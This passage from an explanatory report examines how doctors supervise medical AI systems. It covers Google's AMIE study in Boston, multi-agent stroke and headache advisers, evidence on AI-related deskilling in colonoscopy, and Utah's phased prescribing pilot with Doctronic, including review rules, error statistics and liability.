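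The overseeing doctor remains accountable in either arrangement. With delayed sign-off, the doctor has a complete transcript to cite if something goes wrong, a fuller record than most consultations leave. But the doctor is also accountable for questions that should have been asked and weren't. If Amy Zhang had not volunteered the detail about her vomit, the doctor would have had to notice from the transcript that it was missing.

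### AMIE in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between April and November 2025. This version used one agent instead of g-AMIE's three and was allowed to discuss diagnoses. At the end of the chat, it presented possible diagnoses as topics for patients to discuss with their doctor.

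The oversight was also much closer. Each patient joined a video call and shared their screen, and one of seven physicians watched the entire chat with camera and microphone off. The physician had to stop the chat in any of four situations:

- There was an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else.
- The chat was causing the patient significant distress.
- The physician saw a potential for clinical harm.
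- The patient asked to stop.

After the chat, the physician corrected any mistakes and answered questions. Up to five days later, the patient saw a different clinician for an ordinary appointment. That clinician received the transcript, a summary and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses, but not its treatment plan, which AMIE wrote only for the researchers.

One hundred patients completed the chat, and 98 also attended their appointment. The supervisors did not stop any chats, but they spoke up three times. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and the third corrected AMIE after it placed a past operation in the future. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats. The article followed the study's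 publication in The Lancet, which Schaekermann (2026) announced for Google in October in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*.

The supervisors stopped no chats for safety reasons, which is encouraging, but their remarks are more informative. A patient who needs to know when to go to hospital has a problem that doesn't require stopping the chat. Because supervision was live, the patient heard the answer the same day, whereas delayed sign-off would have meant waiting for the review.

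### How good were AMIE's diagnoses and plans?

Eight weeks after each appointment, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's output read the patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included that diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 88 of the 98 patients (90%). It was among the first three on the list for 73 patients and at the top for 55 (56%). Such a list can help a doctor avoid overlooking something, but a patient reading it alone would have a harder time knowing what to do.

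A test confirmed the final diagnosis for 46 patients. For the other 52, it relied on a clinician's judgement, and many of those clinicians had read AMIE's list before the appointment. If the list influenced them, AMIE would look more accurate than it was. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat lower, but still high, for the patients whose diagnosis was confirmed by a test.

A panel of doctors also compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the clinicians who saw the patients. The panel found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as significantly more practical and more cost-effective. This is expected, because the clinicians could examine the patient and read the medical records, while AMIE had only the chat. With less information, it makes sense to consider more possible diagnoses, but ruling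 them out takes more tests.

Two details weaken the comparison. The panel was not supposed to know which plan came from AMIE, but its members guessed in 84% of cases, and about 70% of those guesses were right (59% of all cases). The researchers also shortened the longer list of diagnoses in each case, usually AMIE's, to match the other. Google Research's summary that diagnostic accuracy was "comparable to primary care providers" slightly overstates the result, because the panel rated the quality of both sets of diagnoses but the study measured only AMIE's accuracy against the final diagnosis.

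Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the appointments. In 16 of these, they had no chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary beforehand. In the other 44, they found it helpful in three-quarters of appointments and somewhat harmful in one. They said it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 57% of cases, but the study cannot show whether the changes were for the better. In interviews, clinicians compared AMIE's notes to those of a third-year medical student.

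### What a study of 100 patients can show

Every patient in the study used AMIE, so there was no comparison group. The study can show that the procedure works in a busy clinic, and it would probably have revealed any serious problem that affected about one patient in ten. It also revealed practical difficulties that a simulation would miss. Of the 114 patients who started, seven dropped out because of technical problems or departures from the protocol, and another five because the system failed. Partway through, AMIE became so slow that the researchers switched to a smaller model, so the results combine two versions.

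The absence of stops cannot establish that AMIE is safe. Even if one chat in 100 needed stopping on average, more than a third of 100-chat runs would have no stops. The patients were also at lower risk than those a clinic would normally see, because staff had already redirected emergencies and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints. Two patients who had booked appointments for something else turned out during the chat to have one of these excluded concerns. Brodeur and colleagues note that no patient needed to be sent to emergency care, so AMIE's ability to recognise an emergency in a real clinic is still untested.

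Participants also had to speak English and own a computer, and they were younger than the clinic's usual patients. They knew a physician was watching, which may have made them more cooperative. Although their attitudes towards AI improved after the chat, fewer than half thought AMIE seemed honest and trustworthy or would keep their information confidential.

The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether patients recovered sooner, had fewer unnecessary tests or spent less time with their doctor than they otherwise would have. It also could not show a saving in staff time, because a physician watched every chat in full. Such supervision is reasonable for a first test on real patients, but a clinic that kept it up would need more doctors than before.

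### Later trials

Most of the later work on AMIE has been in simulations. Saab and colleagues found that AMIE's plans were no worse than those of 21 doctors in 100 simulated cases, each with several visits. Google has since extended the system to video consultations with actors.

The important exception is a nationwide randomised study with Included Health, an American healthcare provider. Google Research announced the study in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* and reported in *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* that it was still under way in August 2026. Randomisation should let the researchers compare the care patients receive with and without the AI. To find out whether a reviewing doctor improves the AI's work, they would also need ratings from before and after the review, as in the g-AMIE simulation.

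## Teams of AI agents that advise doctors on treatment

In the g-AMIE simulation, doctors edited and approved a draft that AI agents had written. Other medical systems show doctors a recommendation beside the patient's records and let them decide. One of the better-tested systems advises on ischaemic stroke, in which a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the brain. In an experiment with 12 doctors, the system's advice raised the share of correct treatment decisions from 73.1% to 88.6%. The doctors worked from case files, so no patient's treatment depended on the advice.

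### How the stroke system reaches a recommendation

Doctors can treat an ischaemic stroke by dissolving the clot with a drug (thrombolysis), by pulling it out through a tube in the artery (thrombectomy), or with standard medical therapy. Thrombolysis and thrombectomy can restore the blood supply, but only some patients qualify, and doctors have only a short time to give them. Thrombolysis can also cause dangerous bleeding. Some patients who seem to have had an ischaemic stroke have a different condition.

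Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, describe a system with three agents:

1. A summary agent reads the case file and extracts the relevant symptoms, medical history, test results and imaging reports.
2. A reasoning agent works through four diagnostic steps, which neurologists, radiologists and emergency doctors condensed from clinical guidelines.
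3. An answer agent has to choose thrombolysis, thrombectomy, standard medical therapy or "not an ischaemic stroke".

The system also classifies the probable cause of the stroke. The agents work in a fixed order, without voting, debate or an orchestrator, so they resemble the stages of one program more than a team. If the summary leaves out a blood-thinning drug, that omission alone may make the recommendation wrong.

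### Accuracy on written cases

Yan and colleagues tested the system with several language models on three sets of past cases. For the hospital cases, the correct answer was the treatment the patient had received, once two senior stroke doctors had confirmed that it followed the guidelines.

| Cases | Number | Models alone | Models with the three agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital, 2018–2025 | 1,055 | 54.6–73.7% | 68.7–85.1% |
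| Second hospital, 2018–2025 | 721 | 58.7–69.8% | 67.1–81.3% |
| Published case reports, mostly difficult | 144 | 50.7–64.6% | 66.7–75.0% |

These ranges exclude the weakest model, which reached only 54.1% with the agents. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, rose from 68.5% to 83.0% over all three sets, but its output still contained an invented fact in 10.9% of cases and an omission in 14.7%.

Little of the gain came from using several agents. When Yan and colleagues tested the components separately, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 6.3 percentage points over a direct answer, and a fixed list of options raised it by 3.8 points over free text. A single model could receive the four steps and the list of options in one prompt. The summary agent added 0.6 points. It added 4.1 points when the task was to classify the cause of the stroke, but the fixed options lowered accuracy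 on that task by 5.1 points.

### Twelve doctors with and without advice

For the experiment with doctors, Yan and colleagues enrolled 161 new patients between February and May 2025. They randomly assigned each patient's case to be reviewed with or without the system's recommendation and reasoning. The doctors came from four Chinese cities and provinces and included stroke specialists and non-specialists. A decision counted as correct if it matched the final decision of the hospital's multidisciplinary team.

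| Doctors | Correct without advice | Correct with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Junior non-specialists | 60.0% | 84.6% |
| Junior specialists | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Senior non-specialists | 66.7% | 85.0% |
| All 12 doctors | 73.1% | 88.6% |

Senior specialists gained less, and the improvement for the experts was not statistically significant. They had fewer mistakes to correct.

Yan and colleagues do not report how often the advice turned a right decision into a wrong one. They could not have measured this, because no doctor judged the same case before and after seeing the advice. The rise of 15.5 percentage points is a net figure. If the two groups of patients were equally difficult, the advice could have corrected 15.5 decisions in every 100 and made no right ones wrong, corrected all 26.9 wrong decisions and made 11.4 right ones wrong, or done anything in between. A hospital would want to know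 how many right decisions the advice made wrong, since it might be able to prevent those errors by changing how the advice appears on the screen.

With advice, the three less experienced groups in the table all scored between 83% and 85%. DeepSeek-R1, the model that advised them, scored 83.0% with the agents on the earlier cases. The cases were different, so the similarity in scores may be a coincidence, but we would expect it if these doctors mostly adopted the recommendation. A junior doctor who does that will make better decisions on average but will catch few of the system's errors.

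The paper is also unclear about how many decisions it counted. It states that a single doctor judged each case, which would give 161 decisions, but the reported margin of error is much too narrow for that number. The margin would fit roughly 1,900 decisions, about as many as 12 doctors would make if each judged every case.

### Do several agents beat one good model?

A fair comparison between a team of agents and a single model gives both the same information. *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came close to this. A secondary headache has an underlying cause, such as bleeding or an infection, and some of these causes need urgent treatment. Family doctors look for warning signs called red flags.

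In this system, an orchestrator reads the case and decides which of seven specialist agents to consult. Each specialist checks for one red flag, such as a stiff neck or a sudden, extremely severe headache, and answers yes or no with a reason. The orchestrator sometimes fails to call a specialist it has selected, so a backup step runs any that were missed. The program then collects all the answers.

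Wu and colleagues tested five small open models on 90 published cases. They gave each model either a plain question about each red flag or a definition and decision rules taken from guidelines. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of red flags found with the share of alarms that were correct, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model | One model, plain questions | Team, plain questions | One model, guidelines | Team, guidelines |
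|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-30b | 0.542 | 0.563 | 0.495 | 0.605 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.474 | 0.469 | 0.459 | 0.568 |
| Qwen-14b | 0.568 | 0.530 | 0.556 | 0.603 |
| Qwen-8b | 0.557 | 0.376 | 0.520 | 0.594 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.530 | 0.408 | 0.508 | 0.519 |

The team did better than the single model in all five cases with guidelines, but worse in four of them with plain questions. But most of the single models did best with plain questions, and measured against those scores, the team's advantage shrinks to between 0.035 and 0.094 for four models and disappears for Llama. The single model also had to check all seven red flags in one step. Wu and colleagues did not test a single model answering seven separate questions in turn, which might have worked as well as the team.

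The best team found about 80% of the red flags in an average case, and about 60% of its alarms were correct. The same model working alone with plain questions found slightly more red flags but raised more false alarms. Wu and colleagues consider the team's accuracy insufficient for clinical use, and they did not test whether it helped doctors. Every patient in the test had a secondary headache, so the results do not show how many people with ordinary headaches the system would send for urgent examination.

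*Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026) compared Meta's Llama-4 model alone with OpenManus, an agent system built on it. Llama-4 alone found the right diagnosis in 51.4% of 214 simulated consultations. Three versions of OpenManus scored 48.1%, 56.5% and 60.3%, none significantly different from Llama-4 alone. The best version searched the web about 2,000 times, so any advantage may have come from extra information. It took 69 seconds per case, compared with 32 for Llama-4 alone, and processed nearly 12 times as much text.

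OpenManus did significantly better than Llama-4 on a set of 862 difficult exam questions, with 30.3% correct against 23.2%, but it processed about 100 times as much text. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning*, used questions from the same sources to compare agent teams with o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. On its own, o3-mini scored 27.8%. Telling it to reason step by step raised this to about 33%, and a team of o3-mini agents called MDAgents scored about 35%. With the three other models that Shao and colleagues tried, the same kind of team scored at least two percentage points lower than a single model reasoning step by step.

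The choice of model mattered more than the number of agents. Teams built on the older GPT-4o cost 10 to 100 times as much to run as o3-mini alone and were about as accurate. Shao and colleagues also found that teams can amplify mistakes that their members share, which is a risk when every agent runs on the same model. The models in all these studies are now old, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

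Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026) report in *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* that orchestrated agents maintain their accuracy under heavy workloads better than a single agent does. This is plausible, since a model that handles many tasks at once may confuse them. But for a single decision about one patient, the evidence supports starting with a good model and clear guidelines, and adding agents only if they improve the result in a direct comparison.

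An extra 37 seconds would matter little for most diagnoses. Computing costs would matter more if the system continuously read a clinic's notes and flagged patients who may need urgent examination, as Wu and colleagues envision.

### From correct answers to better outcomes

Much of the medical work on a prepared case is already done, because someone has taken the history, ordered the scan and written down the findings. Yan and colleagues also excluded patients who had incomplete information, had another urgent condition or refused treatment. They did not measure how long decisions took, although a correct recommendation for thrombolysis is useless if it arrives too late.

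Consultations in *AgentClinic*, the simulation that Liu and colleagues used, are also artificial because a language model plays the patient and the doctor is limited to 20 exchanges. Three human physicians who tried it averaged 54%, but their scores varied very widely. Their scores probably reflect the unfamiliar format as well as their medical skill.

Accuracy also gives all errors equal weight. Of the 161 patients in the stroke experiment, 112 received standard medical therapy. A rule that always chose this option would have been right about 70% of the time, better than the junior non-specialists did without advice. But it would have denied thrombolysis or thrombectomy to all 47 patients who received them. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research* (Ahn, 2026) gives another example, an AI agent for cancer care that doctors tested on 20 fictional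 patients. Of the 245 parts of its answers that they assessed, 91% were correct, but six were potentially harmful.

Ahn recommends starting with silent trials, in which the system runs on real patients but nobody acts on its output. Later trials should measure safety, missed findings, staff workload and patients' outcomes. For stroke, this means recording deaths, disability some months later, bleeding after thrombolysis and the time from arrival to treatment. Researchers could randomly assign whole hospitals to use the system or not, since a doctor who learns from the advice on one patient may apply the lesson to the next.

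Such a trial should also record the doctor's own choice before seeing the advice, at least in a sample of cases where this causes no delay, to reveal any decisions that the advice makes worse. Some of the hospitals could use a single model with the same guidelines, to show whether the extra agents help patients.

### Does relying on AI weaken doctors' skills?

Doctors who become used to good advice may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence concerns a single AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous).

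*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the introduction. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). On days when the tool was on, the rate was 25.3%. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

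Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less attentive because they had come to rely on the tool. But this was an observational before-and-after study, and other explanations are possible:

- Including those with AI, the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggests that the heavier workload may have caused the decline.
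- Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways.
- The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest drops, which could be regression towards the mean.
- The rate fell by 15.1 points for the five female doctors and by 2.9 points for the 14 male doctors, and the men's drop was not statistically significant. A few individuals may therefore account for much of the result.

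The number of advanced adenomas (the more worrying kind) per examination did not change. In a published reply to critics, Budzyń and two colleagues described the study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

A later Norwegian study found no significant loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after they stopped. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Experienced doctors did so in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. For inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. The tool helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it, but after adjustment for differences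 between patients, neither group's detection rate afterwards differed significantly from its rate before.

The Norwegian study does not directly replicate the Polish one, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A temporary loss of attention could therefore have disappeared before the final Norwegian measurements. The Norwegian study found no significant change, but its margin of error for experienced doctors would allow a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish fall.

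Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after the tool arrived. Ordinary learning over those three years could have hidden a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Together, these studies make a loss of skill plausible but do not establish it.

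Even less is known about doctors who train with AI from the start. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a 2026 analysis of five randomised trials, concludes that AI helps trainees find more adenomas. None of the trials measured whether patients later developed bowel cancer, and the analysis's priority for research is how trainees later perform without AI. The same question arises for stroke, where the least experienced doctors gained most from the advice. If they rarely decide alone, they may never learn to recognise a bad recommendation.

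In a letter responding to the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may simply be shifting their attention to other parts of the work. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. A stroke unit could follow this advice by having junior doctors write down their own decision in some non-urgent or past cases before they see the system's.

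## Utah's prescribing pilots: doctors' review withdrawn in stages

In the medical systems described so far, a doctor took part in every case. Utah is testing an arrangement that gradually removes the doctor from most cases. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI there to renew prescriptions, mainly for chronic conditions. At first, a doctor must approve each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Later, doctors review renewals after they have gone to the pharmacy, and eventually they check only a sample.

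The pilot involves real patients, so it provides evidence from routine use, but most of that evidence comes from Doctronic's own doctors. In August 2026 the pilot was still in its first phase. Doctronic's proposal, part of its agreement with the state, calls the system "multi-agent". It describes the tasks the system performs but not how the agents divide them, so the pilot is better evidence about human review than about how agents work together.

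### How a patient renews a prescription

The law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but a state office can suspend Utah's rules for a company during a supervised trial. The terms of Doctronic's trial are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although the document is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. It lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to a year. Utah cannot waive federal law, but Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

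The agreement lists 192 drugs, from vitamin D to antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances, which are drugs that the law restricts because people may abuse them. The system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a treatment or change one. A renewal works like this:

1. The patient creates an account and proves their identity through an outside verification company.
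2. The patient uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug, the dose and the name, and checks that the name matches.
3. The system looks up the patient's prescriptions in Surescripts, a national network that holds dispensing records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it escalates the case to a doctor.
4. A chat program interviews the patient. It asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any blood tests the patient should have had.
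5. The system applies clinical guidelines, then either approves the renewal or escalates the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.
6. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors. The patient can also ask for a doctor at any point.

The charge is $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article by a law firm.

### The three phases

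| Phase | Patients | What doctors must review | What happens to an error they notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it | They stop it before the patient gets the drug |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the system has issued it | They can contact the patient, who may already be taking the drug |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | They can correct it, but most renewals go unchecked |

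Accounts of the first threshold differ. Nolan (2026) reports in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs* that doctors review the first 250 renewals in each medication category, as does Dinsmore. But the agreement refers to the first 250 patients "processed through the system" and sets no separate count for each type of drug. It lists nine classes of drugs, so a count by class would require 2,250 reviews before the first phase could end. With one overall count, 250 patients renewing one drug each would give an average of 1.3 cases per drug. Doctronic may choose to review more cases than the agreement requires.

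Press accounts also understate the review required in the second phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires doctors to review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients.

The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often the system approves renewals, how often doctors agree and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy, but it sets no figure that would allow or prevent a move to the next phase. In April 2026 the state wrote that Doctronic must first demonstrate "consistent safety", which leaves officials to decide what meets that standard.

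A separate Utah pilot with the company Legion has clearer rules. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with the system in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. This allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. The rule's value depends on how agreement is defined, but it stops a company from deciding after the fact that its results were satisfactory.

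### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the first doctor to review the system's recommendations agreed in 91% of cases. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor then reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

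Applied to 1,000 requests, the published percentages give roughly these numbers:

| What the system did | What the doctors concluded | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (720) | The first doctor agreed | 655 |
| | The first doctor wanted more information, but the second found renewal appropriate | 43 |
| | Neither doctor found renewal appropriate on the information available | 22 |
| Escalated the case (280) | The doctor agreed that the case needed escalation | 193 |
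| | The doctor found the escalation overcautious | 87 |

The 97% figure is biased upward because the second review could only raise the score. If a second doctor had also reviewed the 655 renewals that the first doctor approved, and had questioned 5% of them, both doctors would have approved only about 86% of the system's recommendations.

Neither percentage measures accuracy, because a doctor may approve a renewal without noticing an error, and a request for a blood test doesn't mean the doctor found one. The reviewers also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a recent kidney problem and the interview didn't bring it out, the transcript would give reviewers no sign of it.

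If the second doctors were right, the first doctors delayed about two sound renewals for every doubtful one. That is still worthwhile if a delay lasts a day and an unsuitable drug could put the patient in hospital, but it would be less so if patients ran out of their medicine while they waited.

Doctronic's doctors did the reviewing, and the company has an obvious interest in the result. Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports that the state has started an independent third-party evaluation and will have outsiders validate the reported data. According to the slides, doctors agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. This is encouraging, but a convincing test would need several doctors to judge the same random set of cases without seeing one another's answers.

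The pilot's results look less impressive than Doctronic's earlier claim, reported by Nolan, that its system matches doctors' decisions 99.2% of the time. That figure comes from a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, and both of Doctronic's founders were among its authors. The 99.2% refers to treatment plans that aligned, but the leading diagnosis matched in only 81% of cases. On renewals of a drug for high blood pressure, which is a different task, the first reviewer agreed with the system 91% of the time.

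About three months into the pilot, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk from its disagreements with doctors as none, minor or minor-to-moderate. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards greatly reduced the danger to ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had left most measurements of them for later phases.

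The first two phases save little or no reviewing time, since doctors still examine every renewal. The saving comes in the third phase. If the system still escalated 28% of requests and doctors sampled 5–10% of the renewals, they would see 316 to 352 of every 1,000 requests. Adam Oskowitz, one of the founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to escalate fewer cases. In its data sheet, as quoted by TechTarget, the state welcomes the overcaution and says "we aren't rushing" to reduce it.

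### What a run without serious errors can prove

Suppose that doctors review 250 cases and find no serious error. The true rate might be zero, but it might also be low enough for 250 cases to miss. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent cases contain no serious error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

Nolan reports that Doctronic's founders expected tens of thousands of patients in the first year. The last column shows each limit applied to 20,000 patients.

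| Cases without a serious error | 95% upper limit on the true rate | Serious errors among 20,000 patients at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | About 600 |
| 250 | 1.2% | About 240 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 60 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 2 |

These are the highest plausible rates, not predictions. Even so, 250 clean cases mainly rule out an obviously dangerous system. If renewals seriously harmed one patient in 5,000, there would be a 5% chance of such a case among the first 250 patients and a 22% chance among the first 1,250. On average, four of the 20,000 patients would be seriously harmed.

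The calculation also assumes that doctors recognise every serious error. If they notice only half, the upper limits double to about 2.4% after 250 cases and 0.6% after 1,000. Some harms develop only after the review. For example, a drug may become unsafe over several months as a patient's kidneys decline. The agreement requires Doctronic to report harm it becomes aware of, but a patient who ends up in hospital may never tell the company.

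An overall count can also hide errors with the most dangerous drugs. Suppose that 2% of patients ask for a blood thinner, which can cause severe bleeding. The first 250 patients would then include only five of them, and even with no errors in those five cases, the true error rate could be as high as 45%. Both phases together would include 25, and with no errors in those, the rate could still be as high as 11%. A separate count for each drug class would help, although the company might wait a long time for 250 patients on the rarer drugs.

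Later patients may also differ from the early ones, who may be healthier or more comfortable with technology, or may have no regular doctor. The state acknowledges an unknown self-selection bias. Doctronic hopes to add injectable diabetes drugs and eventually some new prescriptions, such as antibiotics, but good results for blood-pressure tablets would be weak evidence about either.

The system may change too. If Doctronic tunes it to escalate less often after the first phase, the first 250 cases will come from a more cautious version than the one later patients use. Any substantial change to the model, the interview or the approval rules should restart at least part of the count. A bad update could also be a common-cause event, repeating the same mistake for every patient taking a particular drug.

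Sampling can catch common faults but will often miss rare ones. If the system issued 10,000 renewals in a month and made a serious error in ten of them, a 10% random sample would miss all ten about 35% of the time, and a 5% sample about 60% of the time. Doctors would find more errors by sampling heavily from the riskiest drugs and lightly from vitamins, but they should keep some random reviews to estimate the overall error rate.

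### The medical board's objections

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter in April calling on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after patients could use it. They argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the drug still works. Patients who miss these checks may stay on an unsuitable treatment for years.

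The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that doctors were still approving every renewal, that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time, and that the board had only an advisory role. The reply is a good argument against immediate suspension, but it does not answer the board's main objection about what will happen when doctors stop approving every renewal.

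The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy addressed that question more fully in its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Its strongest argument is that ordinary renewals often involve little review. A doctor covering for a colleague may work through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests, and pharmacists in Utah can already dispense some emergency refills without a prescriber's approval. About 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, and without an AI renewal they may face a gap in treatment rather than get a careful consultation.

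However, according to the memorandum, information about recent changes matters most for chronic conditions, which are the pilot's main subject. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not their laboratory results or a doctor's reasons for stopping a drug. The office considered requiring access to full medical records or a free video appointment, but instead recommended that Doctronic offer both and record the patient's reasons for declining.

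The office defended this softer rule partly by saying that the drug list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid. The memorandum itself gives thyroid tests and kidney tests for patients on metformin as examples of useful information that Surescripts lacks.

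Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had also criticised particular drugs. The office responded by proposing several changes:

- Doctronic should remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and similar drugs.
- Before renewing any of three blood thinners, the system should ask about bleeding, recent or planned procedures and drugs that interact with them. Any worrying answer should send the case to a doctor.
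- The system should not renew short courses of steroids, and long-term users of prednisone should see a doctor by day 60.
- Patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone should have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and see a doctor at day 90.

The state's slides later reported that Doctronic had removed one drug but did not name it. Clinicians had reviewed the drug list before launch and left flecainide on it, and public criticism prompted the office to reconsider. People who read a list of drugs can spot a danger that might not appear in thousands of cases, so reviews of the list should continue after the case reviews shrink.

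Other critics worried about what happens as the pilot grows. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Nolan that a small error rate can cause real harm at scale and that doctors must remain responsible for clinical decisions. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes an approved system with less scrutiny than it first faced. TechTarget also quotes Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, who wants common standards for licensing AI systems that do clinicians' work.

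Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises Mello's commentary from March. Mello pointed out that many doctors use an expiring prescription to get patients to come in, so they can check other aspects of their health. Even if an AI renewed the drug correctly, the patient could miss that visit. Mello also criticised the lack of plans for an independent evaluation and for publishing results. The state has since met part of this criticism by publishing the five-month data and beginning an evaluation. It has also set up a joint working group with the medical board.

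### Who answers for a wrong renewal

Doctronic carries malpractice insurance that covers the AI. Nolan reports that the policy is meant to hold the system to the same legal standards as a doctor. The AI cannot own anything or appear in court, so in practice the insurance covers the company. The agreement preserves an injured patient's right to seek compensation and requires Doctronic to record every decision point in the system.

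But Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that its services did not create a doctor–patient relationship. They also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the limit would nearly always have been $200. It is uncertain whether a court would have enforced these terms, but if it had, the malpractice policy would have been little use to patients.

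In its May memorandum, the office proposed that Doctronic delete the malpractice clause, stop denying a doctor–patient relationship for AI renewals and lift the cap on claims about those renewals. In its slides, the state includes changes to clarify liability among the improvements to the pilot. The state should have settled liability before the first patient used the system, since the terms were already public.

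Professional discipline is weaker than it would be for an ordinary prescription. The state agreed not to enforce its ban on unlicensed practice against the authorised use of the AI. It also agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, provided the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. That is fair to a doctor who never saw the case, but it means the named prescriber may be unable to explain the decision. The exemption may not protect doctors who review cases if they approve an unsafe renewal, because they do more than act as the named prescriber.

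### Nolla's acne prescriptions

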